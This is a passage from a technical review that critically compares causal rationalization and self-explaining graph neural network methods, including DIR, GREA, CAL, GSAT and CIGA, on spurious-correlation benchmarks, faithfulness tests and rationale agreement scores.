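DIR is the most accurate in every column, and at b = 0.9 its lead over ordinary training is much larger than the variation between runs. But at b = 0.9 it is only 6.5 points more accurate than guessing, which gives 33.3% with three classes, and only about one of its top five edges belongs to the motif.

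Spurious correlation can't be the main reason for the low scores, because ordinary training reaches only 43% even with the balanced data, where the base is unrelated to the label. The larger test graphs are the likely cause. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph models on out-of-distribution data, that Spurious-Motif combines the two shifts, and they built a version that separates them. With that version, ordinary training reached 68.7% on graphs with new kinds of base and 51.7% on graphs of new sizes.

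DIR makes the size problem worse by selecting a fixed share r of each graph's edges. Wu and colleagues set r to 25%, which is about 9 edges in an average training graph but about 33 in an average test graph. A house has only six edges, so at least 27 of the 33 must come from the base. The predictor receives mostly irrelevant structure even if the extractor ranks every edge of the house first.

Most of DIR's gain comes without the variance term. DIR beats ordinary training by an average of 5.1 points across the four columns, and by 3.6 points without the term. The version without the term still includes both subgraph selection and swapping. SAG Pool does about as well as this version up to b = 0.5 but falls 3.5 points behind at b = 0.9, which suggests that the swaps help as data augmentation, mainly when the correlation is strong. The variance term adds between 0.7 and 2.8 points.

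The comparison with IRM is not a fair test of invariance methods, because Wu and colleagues used random groups of training graphs as the environments. Apart from sampling noise, houses appear with trees equally often in each group, so an invariance penalty has no difference between groups to penalize. They also used a validation set without the spurious correlation to decide when to stop training, so this experiment, like those on text, used some information about the shift. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) still treats Spurious-Motif as a challenging benchmark.

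### Digits, sentences and molecules

Wu and colleagues also used three datasets made from real data. MNIST-75sp contains images of handwritten digits, represented as graphs of up to 75 image patches, with noise added to the test data. Graph-SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, with words as nodes, and its test sentences are much shorter than its training sentences. Molhiv contains molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. The table gives accuracy for the first two datasets and AUC for Molhiv, where an AUC of 50 is chance. "Complement alone" is the score of the classifier that receives only the unselected part.

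| Dataset | Edges kept | Ordinary training | DIR without variance term | DIR | Complement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | 80% | 12.7 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 17.1 |
| Graph-SST2 | 60% | 81.4 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Molhiv | 80% | 76.2 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 51.1 |

The gain on digits is large, but 20% accuracy is poor for ten classes. On sentences and molecules the gains are one or two points, and almost all of them depend on the variance term. A rationale that keeps 80% of a molecule's bonds also explains little.

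The sentiment result casts doubt on DIR's split between rationale and complement. The complement, which DIR discards, predicts sentiment almost as well as an ordinary model does from the whole sentence. Redundancy may be one reason, since a reviewer can express the same opinion twice. Another is that DIR divides edges, not nodes, so a word appears in both parts if the extractor keeps one of its edges and drops another. Swapping the complement then leaves that word in place, and the complement can hardly count as the non-causal part of the sentence.

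### Adding one graph's complement to another's rationale

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, recombine the parts at an earlier stage. (The "environment" in the title is the complement.) In their method, GREA, a GNN encodes the whole graph and the extractor gives each node a weight between 0 and 1. The sum of the node vectors, multiplied by these weights, is the rationale's vector h⁽ʳ⁾. The same sum with one minus each weight is the complement's vector h⁽ᵉ⁾. For graphs i and j, GREA creates a new training example

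hᵢⱼ = hᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ + hⱼ⁽ᵉ⁾

with the label of graph i. It does this for all pairs in a batch, and also trains the predictor on each rationale's vector alone, which is what it uses at test time.

GREA lacks the exclusion guarantee because it applies the extractor's weights when each node's vector already contains information from its neighbours, including those outside the rationale. Replacing the complement's vector therefore leaves traces of the old complement in the rationale's vector.

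The swaps worked well as augmentation for small datasets. The clearest case is a set of 595 polymers, where the task is to predict how easily oxygen passes through the material. The score is R², the share of variation that the model explains. GCN and GIN are two common types of GNN.

| Method | R² with GCN | R² with GIN |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.135 | 0.501 |
| DIR with GREA's replacement | 0.915 | 0.743 |
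| GREA without replacement | 0.459 | 0.400 |
| GREA | 0.941 | 0.930 |

DIR already swaps complements, so the jump from 0.135 to 0.915 suggests that how a method recombines the parts matters a lot. But Liu and colleagues split the polymers into training and test data at random, so this result tests learning from few examples rather than resistance to spurious correlations. Their main tables also lack a GNN trained without any special method. On HIV inhibition, where the test molecules have different core structures from the training ones, replacement raised GREA's AUC from 73.8 to 77.9 with GCN and from 77.7 to 79.3 with GIN.

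The created labels may also be wrong. GREA assumes that a polymer's permeability would stay the same if its complement were replaced with another polymer's, but nobody made or measured such hybrids. Liu and colleagues support GREA's rationales by showing that it selects methyl groups and non-aromatic rings, which chemists associate with high permeability. They criticize DIR for selecting double-bonded oxygens, ethers and nitrogen atoms, which chemists associate with low permeability. But groups that lower permeability also have a causal effect on it, so selecting these atoms was not in itself a mistake, although DIR did overestimate the permeability of these polymers.

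### Causal attention

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, divide every node and edge between the rationale and the complement by attention weights that sum to one. Their method, CAL, minimizes three losses together:

- the cross-entropy of the label predicted from the rationale,
- the divergence between equal class probabilities and the prediction from the complement,
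- the cross-entropy of the rationale's label, predicted from the sum of the rationale's vector and a randomly chosen complement's vector.

Sui and colleagues present the third loss as a backdoor adjustment, with the complement as the confounder. Averaging over many complements resembles the adjustment formula more closely than the label vectors of Interventional Rationalization do. However, the outcome in their causal graph is the model's prediction, so the adjustment concerns what influences the model, not what determines the true label. A low value of the second loss does not show that the complement lacks the motif, because the complement's classifier can minimize this loss by always giving equal probabilities.

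Sui and colleagues built an artificial dataset with four motifs and two bases, a tree and a random network. At the strongest bias, 90% of the houses and 10% of the other motifs come with a tree. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they kept the same bias in the validation data. CAL raised GIN's accuracy on unbiased test graphs from 89.6% to 95.3%. The gain was only 0.2 points when the training data had no bias, so GIN's benefit seems to come from resisting the correlation. The source of the benefit is less clear for GCN, which gained 7.3 points under strong bias and 4.2 points under none. Accuracy fell severely when they replaced the random pairing with each graph's own complement, but it stayed above that of plain GCN. CAL also did about as well as IRM, which was given the true base of each training graph in this experiment.

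CAL improved all three types of GNN that Sui and colleagues tried on each of eight real datasets, mostly by around one point or less. They conclude that distribution shifts are widespread in real data, but for six of the datasets they used ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test graphs come from the same source. Better regularization could explain the improvements on those six just as well.

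### When the cause depends on a second molecule

Whether a substructure matters can depend on context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Shift-Robust Molecular Relational Learning with Causal Substructure*, give the example of a carbon group with three fluorine atoms, which is important for a molecule's solubility in water but may not be for its solubility in oil. Their method, CMRL, predicts how two molecules interact, and selects the causal substructure of the first molecule based on the second.

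CMRL first combines each atom's vector with information about the partner molecule. It then estimates how important each atom is and replaces the vectors of unimportant atoms with random noise. For the swap, it takes a complement from another molecule in the training data, but computes it as if that molecule were interacting with the same partner. This matches the complement to the partner, whereas DIR would draw it from any graph.

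This restriction was necessary. When Lee and colleagues swapped complements without regard to the partner, CMRL did much worse than with no swaps. With no swaps, it came close to the full method.

They also tested how well CMRL predicts whether two drugs interact when at least one has a core structure absent from the training data. CMRL's AUC was 75.3, 82.1 and 83.8 on three datasets, compared with 74.0, 80.2 and 83.8 for CIGIN, the model it builds on. The gains on the first two datasets are small, and a plain GIN reached 75.0 on the first.

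The evidence that CMRL finds the right substructures consists of examples. For one dye, CMRL selected an oxygen–carbon group when the solvent was 1-propanol, a nitrogen–carbon group for 1-butanol and the oxygen–carbon group again for 1-hexanol. Lee and colleagues attribute the first two selections to the falling polarity of the solvent, and the third to the polar OH group in 1-hexanol. But 1-butanol also has an OH group, so by the same reasoning CMRL should have selected the oxygen–carbon group for it too.

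### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gui and colleagues tested DIR on six graph classification and regression datasets, with 20 different shifts between training and test data. DIR did worse than ordinary training on 17 of them. The three exceptions were all molecular tests in which a feature's correlation with the label changed. The largest gain was in predicting HIV inhibition when the correlation between molecule size and label changed, where DIR raised the AUC from 63.3 to 72.6. On motif graphs where the correlation between base and label changed, the situation DIR was designed for, it reached only 72.1%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary training and 80.7% for IRM, this time with real environments.

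DIR did especially badly on shifts to new kinds of graph. Gui and colleagues explain that it only recombines representations it already has. Wu and colleagues had anticipated this problem. If only the test data contain star-shaped bases, the bank has no stars to swap in, so they suggest adding such shapes from prior knowledge.

*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares all three graph methods with ordinary training, over four runs each. The table shows some of the results, measured by accuracy for the motif graphs and AUC for the rest.

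| Test data | Ordinary training | DIR | CAL | GREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif graphs, new bases | 68.7 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 56.7 |
| Motif graphs, new sizes | 51.7 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 54.1 |
| HIV inhibition, new core structures | 69.6 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| Drug activity, new core structures | 62.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Drug activity, new laboratory assays | 64.9 | 66.1 | 74.9 | 71.1 |

CAL and GREA clearly helped with new assays, but all three methods did worse than ordinary training on motif graphs with new bases and on HIV inhibition. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

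Yao and colleagues argue that such methods lose parts of the causal subgraph when they try to identify it directly. Their method, PrunE, trains for accuracy while limiting the total edge weight and pushing the lowest edge scores towards zero, without swapping subgraphs. On motif graphs with new bases it reached 91.5%, although it kept a few strongly correlated edges from the base.

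## Other criteria for subgraphs, and whether the subgraphs explain predictions

Two methods from 2022 look for causal subgraphs without swapping complements between graphs. GSAT limits how much information about the graph reaches the predictor, and CIGA compares the subgraphs it selects from different graphs with the same label.

### Dropping edges at random

A fixed rationale size suits graphs poorly because causal subgraphs vary in size. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give the example of solubility in water, where the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms. They therefore limit information instead of size. With G for the graph and Z for the rationale, the goal is to

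maximize I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; G).

The subtracted term measures how much information the rationale gives about the graph it came from. Suppose each graph has one of three equally common motifs, which determines the label, and a base that matches the motif 90% of the time. The possible rationales compare as follows, in bits.

| Rationale | Information about the label | Information about the graph | Score at β = 0.5 |
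|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Base | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| Motif and base | 1.58 | 2.15 | 0.51 |

Adding the base to the motif reveals more about the graph but nothing more about the label, so the motif alone has the best score.

Since these quantities are hard to compute for real graphs, Miao and colleagues approximate them with a method called Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT):

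1. A GNN computes node vectors, and a small network turns the vectors of each edge's two nodes into a score p between 0 and 1.
2. In training, the model keeps each edge with probability p and drops it otherwise.
3. The predictor, which shares the GNN, predicts the label from the remaining graph.
4. Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus β times the sum, over all edges, of p·log(p/r) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

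Apart from a constant, the sum in step 4 is an upper bound on I(Z; G). It compares each edge's score with a preset rate r of keeping edges, which doesn't depend on the graph. At the default r of 0.7, a score of 0.7 adds nothing to the sum, a score of 1 adds 0.36 nats and a score of 0 adds 1.20. The score of an edge that doesn't help prediction therefore tends towards 0.7, and the score of an edge that the predictor needs tends towards 1. The explanation consists of the highest-scoring edges. But the other edges still reach the predictor about 70% of the time in training, so GSAT lacks the exclusion guarantee.

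Miao and colleagues offer a proof that the causal subgraph Z* maximizes the goal for every β from 0 to 1 if

Y = f(Z*) + ε,

where f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of the whole graph. The independence condition excludes any complement that is an effect of the label, like the verdict in a beer review, since such a complement would contain information about the noise.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that once the label is known, the graph gives no further information about Z*, which is generally false when the label is noisy. Suppose that f(Z*) is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the noise is equally likely to add 0 or 1. A label of 1 then doesn't determine the motif, but the graph does, because it contains the motif. The motif has 0.5 bits of information about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so its score is 0.5 − β. An empty rationale scores zero, which is higher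 whenever β is above 0.5. The gap doesn't affect the theorem if the label and the causal subgraph determine each other, as they do in Spurious-Motif but not in the solubility example, where many different groups have the same effect.

The table shows GSAT's results on Spurious-Motif, where b is the probability that a training graph's base matches its motif. Edge AUC is the percentage chance that a random motif edge scores higher than a random base edge. PNA is another type of GNN. The fine-tuned versions start from a GNN already trained on whole graphs.

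| Model | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Edge AUC, b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 | – | – | – |
| DIR | 45.5 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 49.1 |
| GIN with GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GIN with GSAT, fine-tuned | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| PNA | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 | – | – | – |
| PNA with GSAT | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
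| PNA with GSAT, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 89.5 |

GSAT clearly helps GIN. With the GNN that Wu and colleagues had used for DIR, its lead was even larger, at 53.1% against 39.9% for b = 0.9. But PNA without GSAT does better than any GIN model, and GSAT barely improves PNA's accuracy or even lowers it. Miao and colleagues call PNA's result unexpected. On this benchmark, the type of GNN seems to matter more than the selection criterion.

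At b = 0.9, the fine-tuned GIN ranks motif edges above base edges 84% of the time, but its accuracy is only 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. Evidently, a good ranking of edges doesn't guarantee that the predictor uses them well.

### Comparing graphs with the same label

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, wanted a guarantee that also covers complements caused by the label. Their method is called CIGA. C stands for the hidden cause of the causal subgraph, S for the hidden cause of the complement and E for the environment. They consider two causal graphs:

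- C → Y and C → S ← E. The complement depends on the cause of the label and adds nothing about the label once C is known.
- C → Y → S ← E. The complement depends on the label itself. If labels are noisy, it adds information even when C is known.

In both cases, graphs with the same label should have similar causal subgraphs, whatever their environments. A house attached to a tree looks like a house attached to a wheel, but the tree doesn't look like the wheel. CIGA therefore maximizes I(Z; Y) among the rationales that maximize I(Z; Z′ | Y), where Z′ is the rationale from another graph with the same label. In practice it uses a contrastive loss,

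−log [ exp(s(Z, Z′)) / (exp(s(Z, Z′)) + Σᵢ exp(s(Z, Zᵢ))) ],

where s measures the similarity of two rationales' vectors and the Zᵢ come from graphs with other labels. The loss is low when rationales resemble each other within a class and differ between classes.

CIGA has few informative pairs when the spurious correlation is strong. Two random house graphs have different bases 56% of the time at b = 0.6, but only 18.5% of the time at b = 0.9. In the other pairs, the bases look as alike as the houses do.

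With no size limit, the whole graph would also satisfy the similarity condition. One version of CIGA fixes the size of the rationale. The other version also maximizes the complement's information about the label, as long as the complement doesn't predict the label better than the rationale does. This rewards the extractor for leaving the tree in the complement. MRD and 3PLAYER instead train the extractor to leave nothing predictive there.

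Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that every solution to either objective has the lowest possible worst-case loss across environments. Besides the causal graphs, the proof assumes that

- the functions that produce the causal subgraph and the whole graph from their hidden causes are invertible,
- every training environment supplies the same number of graphs,
- the causal part varies no more than the spurious part within a class, H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y).

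The fixed-size version also needs all causal subgraphs to have the same known size. The assumption about variation fails if, for example, the causal part matches a binary label 75% of the time and the spurious part matches it 85% of the time, which makes H(C | Y) 0.81 bits and H(S | Y) only 0.61. As with InvRat, the theorem describes the optimum and doesn't show that training will reach it.

The table gives accuracy on Chen, Zhang and colleagues' version of Spurious-Motif. ASAP is a GNN that selects subgraphs without CIGA's additional terms.

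| Method | b = 0.33 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 |
| DIR | 58.7 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| ASAP | 64.9 | 64.9 | 57.3 |
| CIGA, fixed size | 71.1 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| CIGA, informative complement | 77.3 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary training, no shift | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

The version with the informative complement did best in every column, though accuracies varied by three to nine points between runs. The fixed-size version did worse than ASAP at the two stronger biases. These numbers aren't comparable with GSAT's, because ordinary training did 11 points better here at b = 0.9 than GIN did in Miao and colleagues' experiments.

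On drug data, CIGA improved on ordinary training by around one point of AUC, such as 73.2 against 71.8 for new laboratory assays. On a graph version of the coloured digits, its accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 14.0% for ordinary training.

### Learning without environment labels

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, ask what any method needs when the environments are unrecorded. In their example, each graph has a binary label and consists of a causal piece and a spurious piece. The causal piece disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, while the spurious piece's rate of disagreement varies between environments.

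Suppose the causal piece disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and the spurious piece 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The spurious piece predicts better, so an extractor may select it. DIR and GREA would then attach random causal pieces to it and keep the label. In the resulting graphs, the causal piece disagrees with the label 50% of the time, which makes it useless for prediction, while the spurious piece still disagrees only 15% of the time.

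Other methods infer environment labels, which can be impossible. If the causal piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in two equally large environments, and the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other, both disagree 20% of the time in the pooled data. The pooled data would be the same if the pieces swapped roles. This applies the argument of Lin and colleagues to graphs.

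Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two conditions to make the problem solvable:

- **Variation sufficiency.** Every spurious subgraph's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments, while the causal subgraph's relation stays the same.
- **Variation consistency.** Either the causal or the spurious part has the stronger relation to the label in all training environments. Their formula, H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y), only requires the strengths to differ, which is also true in the counterexample, but their explanation makes the intended meaning clear.

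They say variation consistency resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it doesn't do so alone. In that example, a feature that matches the label 85% of the time overall is the stronger one in both environments, whether it is the cause or the effect. Both possible processes therefore meet the condition, so a method still has to determine which one produced the data.

Their method, GALA, relies on an assistant model for this:

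1. Train the assistant so that it picks up the spurious piece, for example by ordinary training.
2. Separate the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
3. Train the extractor with a contrastive loss like CIGA's, but pair graphs with the same label from opposite groups.

If the assistant uses only the spurious piece, that piece agrees with the label in every correctly classified graph and disagrees with it in every misclassified one. Paired graphs then never share a spurious piece, so the extractor has to find something else they have in common. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that this identifies the causal subgraph under their conditions, and they found improvements of up to 30% on 12 datasets. But in the two-piece example, an assistant that had learned the causal piece would lead the extractor to select the spurious one. EIIL fails in the same way when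 its reference model learns the right feature.

### Feeding edge scores back to the model

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, from January 2026, describes a way to improve a trained GSAT model without changing its design. The extractor scores every edge, then scores the graph again with each edge weighted by its first score. The method multiplies each edge's new score by its old one and gives the products to the predictor. The rescoring can be repeated.

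An edge that scores 0.9 on both passes ends up at 0.81, and one that scores 0.5 on both ends up at 0.25. Multiplying the scores therefore widens the gaps, but it can't change the ranking unless the extractor gives different scores the second time. In an ablation that kept only the newest scores, more passes did not consistently improve results.

The paper also fine-tunes the model for ten epochs to minimize its prediction loss plus the average difference between the masks from successive passes. The table shows the results with GIN on Spurious-Motif.

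| Model | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Edge AUC, b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| Self-reflection | 53.4 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Self-reflection, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 |

The ranking of edges improved by 8.5 points under the strongest correlation, but accuracy barely changed. With another type of GNN, called LE, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 45.8% to 58.0% at b = 0.7. At b = 0.9, accuracy rose only from 41.3% to 43.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

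The consistency term's contribution is doubtful. An extractor that scores every edge 1 satisfies the term perfectly, and no other term in the fine-tuning loss limits the size of the rationale. At b = 0.9 with GIN, fine-tuning with GSAT's original loss gave better edge AUC (82.3) and accuracy (44.4%).

Self-reflection can also lower performance where spurious correlations are weak. On two molecular datasets, GIN's AUC for predicting labels fell from 73.8 to 68.3 and from 62.5 to 57.0. The paper also reports a rise from 77.6 to 96.9 on HIV inhibition, but this is hard to interpret. Very few of those molecules inhibit HIV, so a model that always answered "inactive" would have an accuracy close to 96.9%. The rise may come from confusing accuracy with AUC.

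### How unselected edges reach the predictor

A text model that blanks out unselected words keeps them from the predictor. Graph models often let information from outside the selected subgraph reach the predictor, even when they present that subgraph as the basis of the prediction. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) identify four ways this information can leak into the prediction.

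- Soft scores let every edge through. A score of 0.01 shrinks the message along an edge, but a later layer can multiply it by 100. In GSAT, the scores of irrelevant edges aren't even small. Take a graph with 36 edges, about the average for Spurious-Motif's training data. If six motif edges score 1 and thirty base edges score 0.7, the base has 78% of the total weight.
- The predictor may reuse node vectors that the extractor computed on the whole graph, which causes the same kind of leak as in GREA. After three rounds of message passing, the vector of a house node can contain information about parts of the tree three steps away, and cutting the edges afterwards doesn't remove it.
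- The final step may combine the vectors of all nodes. A node that has lost all its edges still contributes its own vector, so the predictor can estimate the size of the base.
- Some GNNs add a virtual node connected to all the others, which passes messages between rationale and complement.

GSAT uses soft scores and combines all the nodes. CIGA keeps only the top-scoring edges and combines only the rationale's nodes, but some versions reuse the extractor's vectors. Even a model that blocked all four routes would still have the gap found in text models, because its extractor takes the whole graph as input.

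### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers test these explanations by changing the input. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation changes. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested three designs on four datasets. GISST learns scores for edges and features, while ProtGNN and PIGNN compare a graph with learned prototypes. As a baseline, the researchers repeated each test with random subgraphs of the same size.

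The explanations were often no better than the random subgraphs. One version of PIGNN perfectly distinguished graphs with a house from graphs with a five-node cycle. But when it received only the complement of its explanation, its answer changed between right and wrong in just 1% of cases, compared with 50% for the complement of a random subgraph. GISST did better on the same graphs. Keeping only its explanation changed whether the answer was right in 14% of cases, compared with 32% for a random subgraph. On molecules that may or may not cross the blood–brain barrier, however, keeping only GISST's explanation changed this in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for a random subgraph, with large differences between runs. Small subgraphs of either kind may lead a predictor to make mistakes because they look unlike whole graphs.

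Which method scores higher also depends on how sufficiency is tested. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues measured it on motif graphs for GSAT, CIGA and LECI, a method that uses adversarial training to find invariant subgraphs. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the test could replace the complement with another graph's, but GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82 when the test only deleted edges from the complement. They also found that a common measure of necessity hardly changes when explanations are padded with extra edges. GSAT's explanations scored 18 on it when they contained the top 30% of edges and 21 when they contained the top 90%. Over the same range, scores on their own measure, which deletes a number of edges that doesn't depend on the explanation's size, fell from 54 to 34.

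They then tried to block the leaks. The table shows some of the results on shifted test data. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

| Model | Motif accuracy | Motif faithfulness | Coloured-digit accuracy | Coloured-digit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 | 58 | 26 | 48 |
| LECI, combining only the rationale's nodes | 86 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| CIGA | 46 | 38 | 23 | 36 |
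| CIGA, using raw node features | 53 | 49 | 13 | 49 |
| GSAT | 75 | 58 | 25 | 48 |
| GSAT, hard scores | 86 | 42 | 14 | 44 |

Combining only the rationale's nodes helped LECI greatly on coloured digits. Hard scores, which should block the most obvious leak, made GSAT's explanations less faithful on both datasets. In a separate experiment on motif graphs, hard scores reduced GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%, and its accuracy was about as low on the training data. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training with exact zeros.

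The models tended to give nearly all edges similar scores on sentences from film reviews and on a drug dataset, and an ordinary GIN was about as accurate on both. It may be that no small subgraph determines those labels.

These leaks can also make a model less robust. If an extractor always selects exactly the house but information about the tree still reaches the predictor, replacing the tree can change the prediction, so the model isn't invariant even though its rationale is. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove this. They also prove an upper bound on the difference between a model's average fit on familiar and on shifted data. The bound grows as the model's subgraphs get further from the causal one or less sufficient. Across three models and three motif datasets, the difference was smaller for models with better explanations (correlation −0.83). Their measure of explanation quality combines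 faithfulness with how well the model finds the causal subgraph, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

### Small explanations with zero faithfulness

Training for a small rationale can conflict with faithfulness. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as a smallest subgraph for which the predictor gives the same label as for the whole graph. They prove that the losses of GSAT and GISST are lowest exactly when the model selects trivial explanations, if the predictor always gives the true label and the extractor makes hard selections.

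Suppose that the label is whether a graph has at least one edge, and the graph is a triangle. Any one of its edges is a trivial explanation. Deleting that edge leaves two others, so the label doesn't change and the explanation's necessity is zero. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is also zero, even though sufficiency is perfect. The single edge is still a correct reason for the label, so zero faithfulness here means that the explanation is incomplete. MRD has the same problem when a review states the cause twice.

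Trivial explanations can also fail to show which rule a model uses. For example, one model might use the rule "the graph has an edge" and another the rule "every node has an edge". For any graph that satisfies both rules, the trivial explanations are the same single edges, so a user couldn't tell the rules apart.

These models are better suited to labels that depend on the presence of a motif. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that a trivial explanation for such a label stays sufficient no matter how much of the original graph is added back. This supports using these models on tasks like Spurious-Motif, but only if the predictor has learned the right rule. If it has learned to recognize trees instead, the smallest subgraph that preserves its prediction is part of a tree.

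Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that many self-explaining GNNs can reach the lowest possible error with explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they can also arise in ordinary training. Most faithfulness measures can miss these explanations, so the paper proposes a new measure, which detected both the planted and the natural ones. Text extractors can fail in a similar way by learning a code, such as a full stop for "positive".

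### Scores that change on a second pass

If a subgraph contains everything the model needs, the extractor should select the same edges when it receives that subgraph as input, but it often selects different ones. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace the change to message passing. The edge scores from the first pass alter how much each neighbour contributes to a node's vector, and the extractor computes the second set of scores from those altered vectors.

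On graphs with a house or a five-node cycle, the scores of motif edges stayed mostly stable, while those of some other edges changed a lot. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a stable signal for some edges, either high or low, and scores the rest by their surroundings. In support, they show that the scores of unimportant edges tend to change more when those of neighbouring edges do. But neighbouring edges share a node, and a change to that node's vector can affect all their scores, so this pattern would be likely even if their hypothesis were false.

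A stronger penalty on the size of the explanation made the motif edges unstable too. Accuracy fell from 95–97% under weaker penalties to 81% under the strongest.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores m₁ on the first pass and m₂ on the second, its corrected score is

max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a base edge scores 0.9 and then 0.4, and a motif edge scores 0.8 and then 0.75. With η = 1, the corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.76, which puts the motif edge ahead. The correction needs one more pass and improved explanations across the models and datasets they tried, with about 4–6% more computation.

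Self-reflection also uses a second pass, but it can rank edges differently from Tai and colleagues' correction. If one edge scores 0.6 and then 0.9, and another scores 0.6 both times, self-reflection gives them 0.54 and 0.36, whereas the correction with η = 1 gives them 0.42 and 0.60. Neither method tests whether an edge is causal. If a model has learned to predict "house" from trees, it may give the tree's edges high and stable scores, and both methods would keep them.

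## How far selected words agree with human annotations

Most evidence for causal criteria in text consists of F1 scores against human annotations of beer reviews. Researchers often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, and a weak copied baseline can make a new criterion look much better than it is.

The table combines scores from Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper on MCD and their 2024 paper on MRD. The models selected about 10% of the words, and both papers used the original, correlated reviews. The copied scores come from the Interventional Rationalization paper by Yue and colleagues.

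| Method | Paper | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 2023 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 | Copied |
| RNP | 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | Apparently rerun |
| InvRat | Both | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | Copied |
| Interventional Rationalization | Both | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 | Copied |
| FR | 2023 | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 | Rerun |
| MCD | Both | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | Own method, same score in both |
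| MRD | 2024 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | Own method |

The 2024 paper lists the InvRat and Interventional Rationalization scores as copied, but not the RNP scores, so Liu and colleagues probably ran RNP themselves.

### One baseline, two scores

On appearance, MCD is 40 points ahead of RNP's 2023 score but only 4 points ahead of RNP's 2024 score. Across all three aspects and three rationale lengths, MCD's average lead drops from 30.8 points over the 2023 scores to 7.0 points over the 2024 scores.

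The training data is unlikely to have caused the 36-point difference. Both papers start from the same 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative appearance reviews, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues processed the data the same way as Yue and colleagues. The annotated test sets differ slightly, with 969 appearance reviews in the Interventional Rationalization paper and 936 in the other two, but 33 extra reviews can't explain a difference that large.

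The papers may also calculate the scores differently. If researchers pool the words of all reviews, precision times the share of selected words equals recall times the share of annotated words. For palate, MCD's precision and recall imply that people marked 12.2% of the words, close to the 12.4% that Liu and colleagues report. The copied figures for Interventional Rationalization imply only 9.0%. Yue and colleagues may have averaged over reviews or used different annotations, so the copied and rerun scores are only roughly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

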